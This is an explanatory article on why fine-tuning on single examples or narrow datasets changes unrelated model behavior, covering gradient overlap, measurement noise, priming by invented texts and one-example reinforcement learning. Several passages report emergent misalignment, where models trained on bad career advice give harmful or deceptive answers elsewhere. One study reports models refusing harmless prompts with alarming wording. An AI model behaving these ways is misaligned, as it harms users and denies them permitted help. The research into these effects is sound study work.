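# Side effects of individual fine-tuning examples on unrelated model behavior

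## What counts as a side effect of a fine-tuning example?

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model a task, a style or a fact, but it can also change answers to prompts unrelated to those examples. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short invented texts, one of which links joy to the color vermilion. A model trained on that text then described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

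A side effect is a change in behavior that a training example or dataset causes but the model's developers did not intend. A developer who trains a model on polite replies about billing probably wants it to be polite in every other conversation too, and would call this generalization rather than a side effect. Side effects can also be welcome, though most research concerns the harmful ones.

### Weights, examples and training steps

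A language model is a very large calculation whose results depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by drawing one token after another. It uses the same weights for every prompt, whether the prompt is about water or joy.

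Most training happens before fine-tuning, on trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning uses mainly two kinds of example. A supervised example is a prompt with the response the model should learn to give. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The Olmo 3 models go through a stage of each, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 2,152,112 supervised examples and 259,922 preference pairs in the data for the Instruct version of Olmo 3.

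Training on a supervised example starts with its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability. The training program then computes the gradient, the direction in which the weights must move to change that loss fastest, and takes a small step along it, downhill:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. A preference pair uses a different loss, and a step makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. A step is rarely based on a single example, because the program averages the gradients of a batch. One pass over 5,900 examples in batches of 16 takes 369 steps, and each example contributes to one of them. Many experiments in this field use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computing requirements by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.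 The model still uses the added matrices to answer every prompt.

### Measuring a change in behavior

To compare models' free-text responses, researchers usually measure a behavior rate, the share of sampled responses to a fixed set of prompts that show a given behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measures this rate for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful or deceptive behavior that can appear after training on narrow bad examples. The researchers sample ten responses to each open-ended prompt, because a model's answers vary, and use two other language models as judges. Each judge scores every response from 0 to 100 for coherence and, separately, for the behavior in question. Only responses with a coherence score above 50 are included, so that incoherence isn't mistaken for misalignment. The rate is the share of these responses with a behavior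 score below 30, which count as misaligned.

A rate measured after training is hard to interpret without the rate before training, so Domingues and colleagues also tested the model on the same prompts before fine-tuning. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) say a dataset has a side effect only if the score after training exceeds the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the score before training.

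Domingues and colleagues point out that a model's measured behavior rate can change noticeably with the questions, the judge or the cut-off. The rate also covers only behavior that the prompts bring out. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), one edit to a model shifted its answer probabilities on standard persona questions by only about 0.015 on average, but an automated search through its free-form responses to one such question set confirmed 41 differences on average. An unchanged behavior rate is therefore weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

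To pin a change on one example, the natural comparison is between two training runs. The leave-one-out effect of an example is the difference in a behavior rate between training with it and training without it:

effect of example *z* = rate after training on all of *D* − rate after training on *D* without *z*

Here *D* is the whole dataset. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) makes the same comparison, but measures the loss on a test example instead of a behavior rate. It distinguishes this comparison from one that takes less compute, in which a finished model takes one additional step on the example. The additional step measures the example's effect on the current model, whereas leaving the example out measures how the model would have turned out without it, including any changes in the later steps. The two can disagree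 when a dataset contains two near-copies of an example, because removing one may change nothing even though an additional step on either would have a visible effect.

### Degrees of "unrelated"

The vermilion text has nothing to do with water, but it and the question about water both concern colors. When Sun and colleagues tested prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, the learned word still appeared more often than before, but the effect was much weaker. Whether the example changed "unrelated" behavior therefore depends on how different a prompt must be from the text to count as unrelated.

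Distance from the training data can also be measured in more than one way. Domingues and colleagues measure it by subject, sorting their test prompts into 15 subject areas and dropping those that share an area with the training data, so that a request for malware does not count against a model that learned from insecure code. However, the remaining prompts can still resemble the training data in format. For example, a model trained on bad career advice might give bad advice about scuba diving. The subject is new, but in both cases a person asks for advice and gets a harmful answer. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on similar data and divided their test questions into groups. They found the most misaligned answers on questions about safety and harm, which resemble the training examples most. Misaligned answers were less common on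 questions about the model's persona and worldview, the group furthest from the training data.

Whether a prompt is unrelated to a fine-tuning example also depends on whether wording or meaning is compared. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (Matelsky, Ungar and Kording, 2024) trained a model on single statements and measured the effect on others. The effect depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on shared meaning. Training on an example may therefore strongly affect a prompt that a human reader would call unrelated, if the two share words, and may have little effect on a prompt that is close in meaning but worded differently. A claim about side effects needs to state whether its test prompts differed from the example in wording, meaning or both.

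### Why the effect of one example is hard to see

The bad-advice experiment of Paulo and colleagues shows the scale of the problem. After a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model had trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to 44 general questions were misaligned, up from less than 5%. If each example contributed equally, its share would be

45 points ÷ 5,900 ≈ 0.0076 percentage points

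The measurement is far coarser than that. Ten answers to each of the 44 questions make 440 answers, and a rate of 45% among 440 independent answers has a standard error of

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 440) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

The standard error is about 300 times the average example's share, which is 0.0076 points. An example with 100 times the average effect would move the rate by only 0.76 points, a third of the standard error. Detecting a difference of 0.0076 points between two models, at two standard errors, would take about 340 million answers from each.

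Dropping the assumption that answers are independent would still leave the error far too large. Ten answers to one question tend to agree, so the true error is larger than 2.4 points for a claim about questions in general. It is somewhat smaller than 2.4 points for a claim about these 44 questions alone.

Assigning each example an equal share of the effect is also unrealistic, and is useful only for estimating the order of magnitude. Paulo and colleagues found that removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate, which would have fallen by about 9 points if contributions simply added up. The remaining examples evidently made up for the missing ones, so the leave-one-out effect of a typical example in that dataset may well be smaller than its equal share.

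A second source of noise is the training itself. Two runs on the same data give different models, because the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats a dataset as fixing a whole distribution of possible models, which the removal of an example shifts. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of a single run as a sum:

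output of one run = average output for this data + noise of this run

Averaging over *R* runs with different random seeds divides the variance of the noise by *R*. The noise variance was estimated at about 0.4 times the variance from training on different random subsets of the data for GPT-2, a small language model, and 3.4 times for an image classifier. Both figures are for swapping whole subsets. Changing a single example has a smaller effect but does not reduce the noise.

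Direct tests support this. Nguyen and colleagues trained small image classifiers on as few as 150 pictures and tested whether removing one picture changed the loss on a test picture by more than chance. With 500 pictures, the average *p*-value was 0.69, so the effect of a typical picture was indistinguishable from noise. With 150 pictures, it was 0.33 when the starting weights varied, but only 0.025 when they stayed the same and only the order of the data changed. This is mildly encouraging for fine-tuning, which starts from the same trained model every time. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) also reports that agreement between predicted and measured effects dropped sharply when only a single example was removed.

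Training more models reduces the sampling error but takes more compute. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each version of their dataset, which lowers the error to about 0.7 points, still about 90 times the average share. That figure excludes differences between runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) warns that error bars that pool evaluation scores across runs can understate these differences, and recommends treating each run as one data point.

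The most thorough leave-one-out measurement among these works is in *LoRIF* (2026), which measures the change in loss on test passages and so needs neither sampled answers nor a judge. The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million weights, on 1,024 passages of text, then repeated the training with one passage left out, for each of 50 passages. The runs with and without a passage shared the same starting weights and order of data, which canceled much of the noise. With 50 seeds, this took 2,550 training runs. Testing all 5,900 pieces of career advice with 12 seeds each would take 70,812 runs of a model more than fifty times the size. A change in loss is also only a change in probabilities, which may be too slight ever to alter what the model writes.

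### Four grades of evidence

Because the direct measurement is so expensive, most of what researchers know about side effects comes from other comparisons. They fall into four grades.

| Grade of evidence | Models compared | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-example training | Before and after training on one example, alone or many times over | Can this example change unrelated behavior at all, and which behavior? |
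| Leave-one-out | Trained on a normal mix with the example and without it | How much does this example matter in ordinary training? |
| Subset retraining | Trained on versions of a dataset with different parts removed or kept | Which groups of examples matter more than others? |
| Whole-dataset training | Before and after training on a complete dataset | Does data of this kind have the side effect, and how strongly? |

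Training heavily on one example makes a small effect easier to see. Matelsky and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model on each statement alone. Sun and colleagues put their invented text in one of the eight places in every batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Experiments like these can show that an effect exists and what it affects, but not how large it would be for an example that appears once among two million others.

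Leave-one-out evidence would show what effect a single example had, but it is the scarcest kind of evidence. The GPT-2 measurement provides it for loss in a small model. Paulo and colleagues, who worked with a larger model, state that they have no measurements of the true effects of single examples because the retraining would take too much compute.

Retraining without a group of examples is the practical substitute for retraining without a single one. A fifth of the bad-advice dataset is 1,180 examples, and the choice of which fifth to remove can shift the misalignment rate by several points, enough to measure with a dozen runs. Dividing the group's effect by 1,180 does not give the effect of each example, because examples in a group can duplicate, reinforce or counteract one another.

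Training on a whole dataset produces the largest effects and the best-known cases. The most rigorous version uses a matched control. Domingues and colleagues did this for twelve of their thirteen datasets by training a second model on the same prompts with harmless responses, so any difference between the models must come from the responses, not the topic or format. The datasets of Ye and colleagues hold only about 150 examples each, so each example's average share of the effect is about forty times what it would be in a set of 5,900 with the same overall effect. Even with so few examples, the experiment cannot distinguish a few examples with strong effects from 150 with weak effects in the same direction.

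## Why does learning one example change answers to other prompts?

A training step changes the weights to lower the loss on one example, and the model then uses the changed weights for every prompt. The size and direction of the change in the answer to another prompt depend mainly on how much the gradient for that prompt overlaps with the gradient for the trained example.

### The effect of one small step

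Let A be the training example, and let B be another prompt together with some response to it. One step of plain gradient descent on A changes the weights by −η × g_A, where η is the learning rate and g_A is the gradient of the loss on A. If this change is small, the loss on B changes by approximately the dot product of B's own gradient, g_B, with the change in weights. (To take a dot product, multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results.) Putting the two together gives

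change in loss on B ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

When the dot product is positive, the step on A also lowers the loss on B, so the response in B becomes more probable. When it is negative, that response becomes less probable. If the model had already learned B, this is the simplest form of forgetting. When the dot product is zero, the loss on B stays the same, apart from terms that shrink with the square of η. The probabilities of other responses to the same prompt may still change, because those responses have their own gradients.

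Many fine-tuning runs use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) represents such rescaling with a matrix P, which changes the result to −η × (g_B · P g_A). Weights whose gradients are usually small then count for more, so two examples can overlap strongly under Adam even when their gradients overlap only weakly in the plain dot product.

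### A worked case

A logistic model with two weights is small enough to calculate by hand. It multiplies each of a prompt's two features by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into the probability of label 1:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

With both weights at zero, every prompt has a score of 0 and a probability of 0.50. The training example has features (1, 1) and label 1. Its gradient is

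(probability − label) × features = (0.50 − 1) × (1, 1) = (−0.5, −0.5)

and one step with a learning rate of 1 sets both weights to 0.5. The table gives the effect on four prompts, with label 1 as the response in each case.

| Features | Dot product of gradients | Probability before | Probability after | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the trained prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
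| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The probability for (1, 0) also rises, even though the model never trained on that prompt, because it shares a feature with the training example. The probability for (−1, 0) falls because that prompt has the opposite value of the feature. For (1, −1), the two weight changes cancel exactly.

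The prediction is off by up to 0.12 because a step of size 1 is large. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is ten times smaller and the error is about a hundred times smaller: the predicted change on the trained prompt is −0.050 and the actual change is −0.049.

The size of the step also depends on how improbable the desired answer was. If the model had given label 1 a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.50, the factor in front of the features would have been −0.99 instead of −0.50, and the step about twice as large. At a probability of 0.99, the step would have been a fiftieth of the size. The same factor scales the effect on every other prompt, so one step on an example can have hardly any side effects if the model already gives the desired answer with high probability.

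### Three factors in one update

A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one update into three factors:

change in log-probabilities on B ≈ −η × (current prediction on B) × (similarity of B and A) × (error on A)

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), derives each factor by applying the chain rule to the scores.

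For each token, the error on A is the model's predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.01, that token's error is −0.99, and the update raises its score. The other tokens have positive errors equal to their probabilities, so the update lowers their scores, especially those of the tokens the model would otherwise have chosen.

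The similarity factor is a table in which each entry is the dot product of the gradient of one token's score on B and the gradient of one token's score on A. This table is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny change in the weights. "Empirical" means that researchers calculate it for an actual network at its current weights, whereas the original theory concerned networks of infinite width.

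The current prediction on B matters because probabilities depend only on differences between scores. This factor subtracts the average score change, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities, from each token's own change. Raising one token's score by 0.1 raises its probability by about 2.5 percentage points from 50%, but by only about 0.1 points from 1% or 99%. The same update can therefore visibly change an answer the model was unsure of and barely change one it was confident in.

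In the toy model, the prediction factor for the prompt (1, 0) is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, the kernel is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, and the error is −0.50. With a learning rate of 1, the log-probability should rise by 0.50 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.25, which matches the table.

When the kernel is large, the update can push B toward a wrong answer. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, Ren trained a network for one large step on a picture of a 4. This raised the probability of the label "4" for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, but barely changed the predictions for a picture of a 0.

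Language models probably behave in much the same way. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of different tokens' output scores for the same input, using the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The average similarity was only about 0.02, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction. If the gradients for different tokens overlap as little across prompts, raising a token's score on A will mainly raise the same token's score on B. The spread of "vermilion" to a question about polluted water fits this pattern.

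### Responses with many tokens

Each token in a response is a separate training example whose input is the prompt plus the response tokens before it. The effect of training on A on one token of B's response is therefore a sum over all the tokens in A's response, each with its own kernel entry and error. Two 200-token responses have 40,000 such pairs, whose effects can reinforce or cancel one another.

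Two unrelated prompts can lead to nearly the same input partway through the response, for instance when both responses open with the same polite phrase. Learning one response to a prompt can also change the probability of a different response to that prompt.

In a thesis, Ren fine-tuned models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 supervised examples and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. Rephrased versions of the desired response at first became more probable because they were similar to it. That effect faded as the model's error shrank, but training kept shifting probability from all other responses to the desired one, so the rephrased versions became less probable. Ungrammatical strings, which had little similarity to the desired response, lost probability throughout.

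The clearest side effect was that the probability of answering question A with the answer to question B, another training prompt, kept rising during training, even though the answer did not fit. Ren suggests this may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase from the wrong context. The measurements are averages after training on thousands of examples, so they do not establish how much any single example contributed. Training on a preference pair also lowers the probability of the worse response, which can make even the better response less probable. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

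### Why unrelated prompts share gradients

If each prompt had its own weights, all the dot products between prompts would be zero. In a language model, they all pass through the same layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector of activations, h, by a matrix of weights. The gradient for that matrix combines h with an error signal, δ, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should change. For one token position in each text, the dot product of the two gradients in this layer is

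(h_A · h_B) × (δ_A · δ_B)

Two texts have overlapping gradients in a layer only if their activations overlap and their losses depend on the layer's output in overlapping ways. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for whole models. Under assumptions about how smoothly the later layers respond, the overlap of activations at an intermediate layer sets an upper limit on the kernel.

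Some overlap between features is hard to avoid. A layer with 4,096 activations has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and many researchers think language models represent far more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1 ÷ √4,096 ≈ 0.016, positive or negative. Features with unrelated meanings could therefore affect each other slightly, in a direction that looks arbitrary.

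*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that a handful of directions dominate fine-tuning gradients. If gradients were random within only 100 dimensions, the typical similarity between two of them would be about 0.1, roughly six times the figure for 4,096 dimensions.

Shared formats and openings probably cause more overlap than chance does. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% early in training.

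The researchers then measured the kernel on 25 prompts of each type, looking only at the first token of the response because it largely decides whether the model refuses. Harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes had high similarity throughout training. Because this is a correlation, the researchers also changed the similarity by training the models to separate the activations of the two types before teaching them refusals. These models refused fewer harmless prompts, which makes gradient overlap a likely cause of the spread, at least when models are trained on a thousand refusals together.

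### Does the kernel stay the same during fine-tuning?

The formula for one step uses the gradients at the current weights, so it can predict the result of a whole training run only if the kernel stays roughly constant. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a pretrained transformer, the usual architecture of language models, stays stable if the network is wide enough. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, get equivalent behavior by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights.

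The most direct measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who computed the kernel before fine-tuning and after each of ten passes through the data, then measured the cosine similarity between each later kernel and the original. With LoRA, the similarity was mostly above 0.99 for the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 on financial, medical, legal and mental-health tasks. When they trained all the weights of four models on the financial task, it stayed above 0.985. In a longer run with Llama 3, it was still about 0.999 after 50 passes, but training broke down at a learning rate a hundred times higher.

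Predicting the answers to test questions from the starting kernel alone, without fine-tuning the model, gave 71.6% accuracy on financial tasks, compared with 77.3% for fine-tuning. On the legal and mental-health tasks, the starting kernel did 2 to 3 points better than fine-tuning.

These results support the gradient account for the task being trained, but they are weaker evidence about side effects. In a matrix with 10,000 entries of equal size, 50 could reverse their sign and the cosine similarity would still be 0.99. Smaller entries could change even more with the same effect on the similarity, and the entries for unrelated prompts are likely to be small. The comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning used 100 texts from a single domain, financial sentiment, so it did not test whether the kernel between unrelated subjects stays fixed.

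Other measurements do find changes during fine-tuning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning for entities left out of the training data. The average cosine distance was about 0.11, and the paper attributes roughly 0.05 of that to learning the task's format. The entities' activations also shifted relative to one another, so some of the activation overlaps the kernel depends on must have changed. In *ClusterUCB* (2025), groups of examples with similar gradients at the start of training became less accurate on most benchmarks as fine-tuning went on, though they still captured most of the total influence.

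Ren makes the weaker assumption that the ranking of which inputs affect each other most stays about the same. In the digit network, the kernel's size changed a lot during training, but the ranking was relatively stable. A stable ranking would be enough to predict which prompts an example affects most, though not by how much.

The account also predicts that, from the same starting weights, a small step on A changes the loss on B as much as a small step on B changes the loss on A. Matelsky and colleagues found roughly this in a small image network fine-tuned on single pictures. In Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, the effects were generally asymmetric. Some statements changed the loss on all the others by a similar amount, and some became more probable whichever statement the model trained on. This is evidence against the simplest version of the formula, but not necessarily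 against the role of gradients. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same distance, however small its gradient, and this alone could make the effects asymmetric.

### Why the formula fails over thousands of steps

Even if the kernel stays constant, adding up the effects that each example would have at the start of training gives the wrong total, because the model's errors shrink as it learns. Suppose the toy model trains on 1,000 copies of its example, one after another. The first step raises the trained prompt's score from 0 to 1, so simple addition predicts a final score of 1,000. The actual score is about 7.6, and the last copy adds only 0.001. The prompt (1, 0), which the model never trained on, ends up with a probability of about 0.98, but leaving out any one copy would barely change that.

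Removing a fifth of the copies would lower the trained prompt's score by only about 3%. Shrinking errors may also explain why Paulo and colleagues saw so little difference when they removed a random fifth of the bad career advice.

Small changes in a shared direction can also build up faster than their number suggests. Jung and colleagues measure drift, the overall difference between a model's output probabilities before and after training, on prompts whose answers should stay the same. For small updates, they show that

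drift ≈ ½ × Δ · (F Δ)

where Δ is the total change in weights and F is a matrix that records how sensitive the outputs on those prompts are to each direction. Doubling Δ quadruples the drift. A hundred equal steps in one direction would cause 10,000 times the drift of a single step, whereas a hundred steps in random directions would cause only about 100 times as much. A dataset whose examples all pull the same way can therefore have a clear side effect even if no single example has a measurable one. The approximation holds only while the total change remains small.

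The order of learning matters too, because an early example changes the weights at which the model computes every later gradient. Its final effect therefore includes how it changes what the model learns from other examples. Ren illustrates this with a small network trained on data, some of it wrongly labeled. The prediction for a mislabeled point first moved toward the true class, because correctly labeled neighbors dominated the updates. As the network learned those neighbors, their errors shrank and the prediction turned toward the wrong label.

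*One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) shows that if gradients change smoothly, the maximum error in a gradient dot product grows in proportion to the distance the weights have moved since it was calculated. A score computed once may therefore rank examples well early in fine-tuning and poorly later on. Influence functions try to estimate an example's final effect by using the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss.

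The largest shifts occur when a network develops new features instead of adjusting existing ones. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews experiments on grokking, in which small networks memorize their training data and learn the general rule much later. In some experiments, the kernel moved substantially before the test results improved. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the influence of one example on another can peak sharply or change sign as a model moves between learning stages. They showed this in a toy model and found matching changes in language models. Most of this evidence comes from networks learning from scratch, and a short fine-tuning run at a moderate learning rate is less likely to cause such a transition.

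## Can a single example change behavior it was not meant to touch?

A single example can change behavior it wasn't meant to affect if the model trains on it often enough. Showing a model one short text three times can be enough to make a word turn up in answers where it doesn't belong. A model that attempts one mathematics problem almost two million times during training can double its score on many other kinds of problem. There is much less evidence about examples that appear only once.

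### One invented text at a time

The vermilion answer comes from the broadest of these experiments. Sun and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts. Each text contains one of 12 keywords: three colors, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword fall into 11 categories, ranging from true facts to fantastical stories to a story with its words in random order.

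Each text had its own experiment, in which a fresh copy of the model trained on it alongside ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles. The text filled an eighth of every batch, for 20 to 40 batches. The researchers then gave the model the start of a sentence on the same theme, such as the color of sand, and compared the keyword's probability before and after training:

priming score = average over test prompts *T* of [P_after(keyword | *T*) ÷ P_before(keyword | *T*)]

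memorization score = P_after(keyword | *C*) ÷ P_before(keyword | *C*)

Here *C* is the part of the training text before the keyword. The memorization score measures the intended effect, and the priming score measures the side effect.

The priming score is a ratio, so it can be large even when the effect on the model's output is tiny. If a word's probability rises from one in 100 million to one in 100,000, the score is 1,000, but the word will almost never appear. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled the next ten tokens and counted how often the keyword appeared, with similar results. In some cases, the new word displaced an answer to which the model had given a high probability, such as gray for the color of sand.

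### Which texts spread

Sun and colleagues took eight measurements of each text before training, including its length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability of the keyword at the point where it appeared. "Teacher" is easy to predict in a true sentence about the degree that most states require, while "haggis" is much harder to predict in a text about a compass needle that points to the nearest haggis. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, and those above it caused very little. This threshold was similar for different keywords and for versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama.

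The pattern also held when the text appeared less often. At one presentation every 20 batches, or one in every 160 examples, the pattern was already clear after three presentations. A developer who makes three passes over 160 examples in batches of eight shows the model each example just as often. When the training data contained two texts on different themes, each caused as much priming as it did alone.

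It is still unknown why training on surprising texts affects unrelated outputs more. Improbable words cause larger updates, which would explain the pattern if priming grew in step with memorization. Over the first five training steps, the two grew together in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. They were also less closely linked in FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture as PaLM 2, so architecture alone can't account for the difference. The relationship between surprise and priming was much weaker when the text was placed in the prompt without training.

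### Two ways to reduce priming

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues took the texts that had caused the most priming and had Gemini rewrite them with intermediate steps. One text claims that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange instead of the usual yellow, which makes the word "vermilion" easier to predict before it appears.

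This "stepping-stone" method reduced the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Some of the drop could be chance, since the researchers picked the most extreme cases. But the intermediate steps probably mattered, because simple rewording and adding the claim's consequences both reduced priming less.

The other remedy edits the weight changes rather than the text. After 20 training steps, the researchers undid the largest 8% of the changes. The median priming score fell by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while memorization stayed largely intact. Predictions on Wikipedia text did not get worse. Undoing only the largest 4% had a mild effect.

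The result is odd because keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both memorization and priming. The largest changes are evidently enough for the model to learn the text, but the model can also learn the text without them. Sun and colleagues found the method by accident and have no explanation for it.

Several of these tests, including those of the remedies, used only four of the 12 keywords to save computing time. The priming score counts only the exact keyword, so it would not detect a model that started calling everything "bright red". The effect was much weaker on prompts outside the keyword's theme, so the experiments mostly show a word spreading to questions where it is a possible but wrong answer.

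### An example that appears only once

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) directly measured the effect of a passage appearing once in training, though in a small model learning from scratch. They trained 32 copies of the smallest GPT-2 model in eight groups of four. The copies in each group had identical weights until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for three of the four copies. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented one, or random characters.

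The models learned the passages from this one exposure. Fifty steps later, a model that had seen one of the two readable passages gave that passage's tokens about 4% more probability than a model that had seen the other, in all eight groups. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. If the effect had stayed at its original size, they would probably have noticed it for the invented person, but the final measurement for the real person was too noisy to tell.

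The weights had nevertheless moved a long way. At the end, the distance between a model with a replaced row and its untouched twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different random seeds. This distance was almost the same for all three passages, including the random characters. The loss on later batches also differed from the twin's by about 0.01 at most, with no visible difference between passages. One example can therefore change a model's later development in a way that doesn't depend on the example's content, much as a different random seed would.

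Fine-tuning might preserve more of an example's effect, because it is usually much shorter and leaves less time for the effect to fade. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that the effect of one extra step on a single batch was still measurable thousands of steps later, although a whole batch has more influence than one example among 256.

The same paper compared individual passages by taking one training step of fixed length on each from the same starting weights. The 20% of passages most similar to a target subject accounted for about a third of the improvement on that subject. The rest came from less similar passages, so the effects of a single step spread beyond its subject, at least as improvements in prediction.

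### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning allows far more repetition than supervised training, because the model writes new attempts at the same problem each time. In the version used for math, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes attempts that did better than average more probable and the others less probable.

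In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem. In their best-known example, the task is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight attempts for each copy, or 1,024 attempts per step. The table compares the result with training on 1,209 problems. It shows scores on each part of MATH500, a collection of 500 competition problems, using the version of each trained model that scored best on the whole collection.

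| Type of problem | Before training (%) | After training on the sail problem (%) | After training on 1,209 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37.1 | 88.7 | 91.9 |
| Counting and probability | 31.6 | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| Geometry | 39.0 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Intermediate algebra | 43.3 | 62.9 | 57.7 |
| Number theory | 24.2 | 79.0 | 85.5 |
| Prealgebra | 36.6 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| Precalculus | 33.9 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
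| All 500 problems | 36.0 | 74.0 | 75.2 |

The sail problem is from algebra, but the largest gain was in number theory. Training on a single precalculus problem brought the number theory score to 82.3%, higher than the 66.1% reached by training on a single number theory problem.

A developer would probably welcome all of this as generalization. The changes outside mathematics were smaller and are closer to side effects. On the school science questions in ARC-Easy, the score rose from 48.0% to 52.0% after training on the sail problem and to 55.8% after training on a geometry problem. Training on the 1,209 problems lowered the score to 42.2%. Late in training on one problem, words such as "recheck" became more common in the model's answers to test questions.

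The strangest change was in the model's solutions to the sail problem itself. Within 100 training steps, the model was solving it almost every time, but its test scores kept rising for well over 1,000 more steps. By step 1,860, after about 1.9 million attempts, its solutions to the sail problem had become a multilingual jumble with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to test questions were still readable, and about 74% of them were correct.

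The model can't have learned much mathematics from this problem. Before training, 57.8% of its sampled answers were already 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The reference answer, 12.8, is rounded incorrectly, so the main thing left for the model to learn was the rounding error.

Wang and colleagues' own controls support the same conclusion. When they removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, the MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%, about 70% of the gain from the full method. When they rewarded the answer 929725, which the model almost never gives, the score was 64.4%. Rewarding 4, a wrong but guessable answer, gave only 57.0%, compared with 74.8% for the usual 12.8. These are the best scores reached during each run, so all of them are somewhat inflated, but most of the improvement still did not require a correct answer.

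### Do the rewards matter at all?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further by assigning rewards at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model in the same family, on a large set of problems and gave each attempt a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its answer. The model's MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards and 26.0 for one-example training. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from somewhere else.

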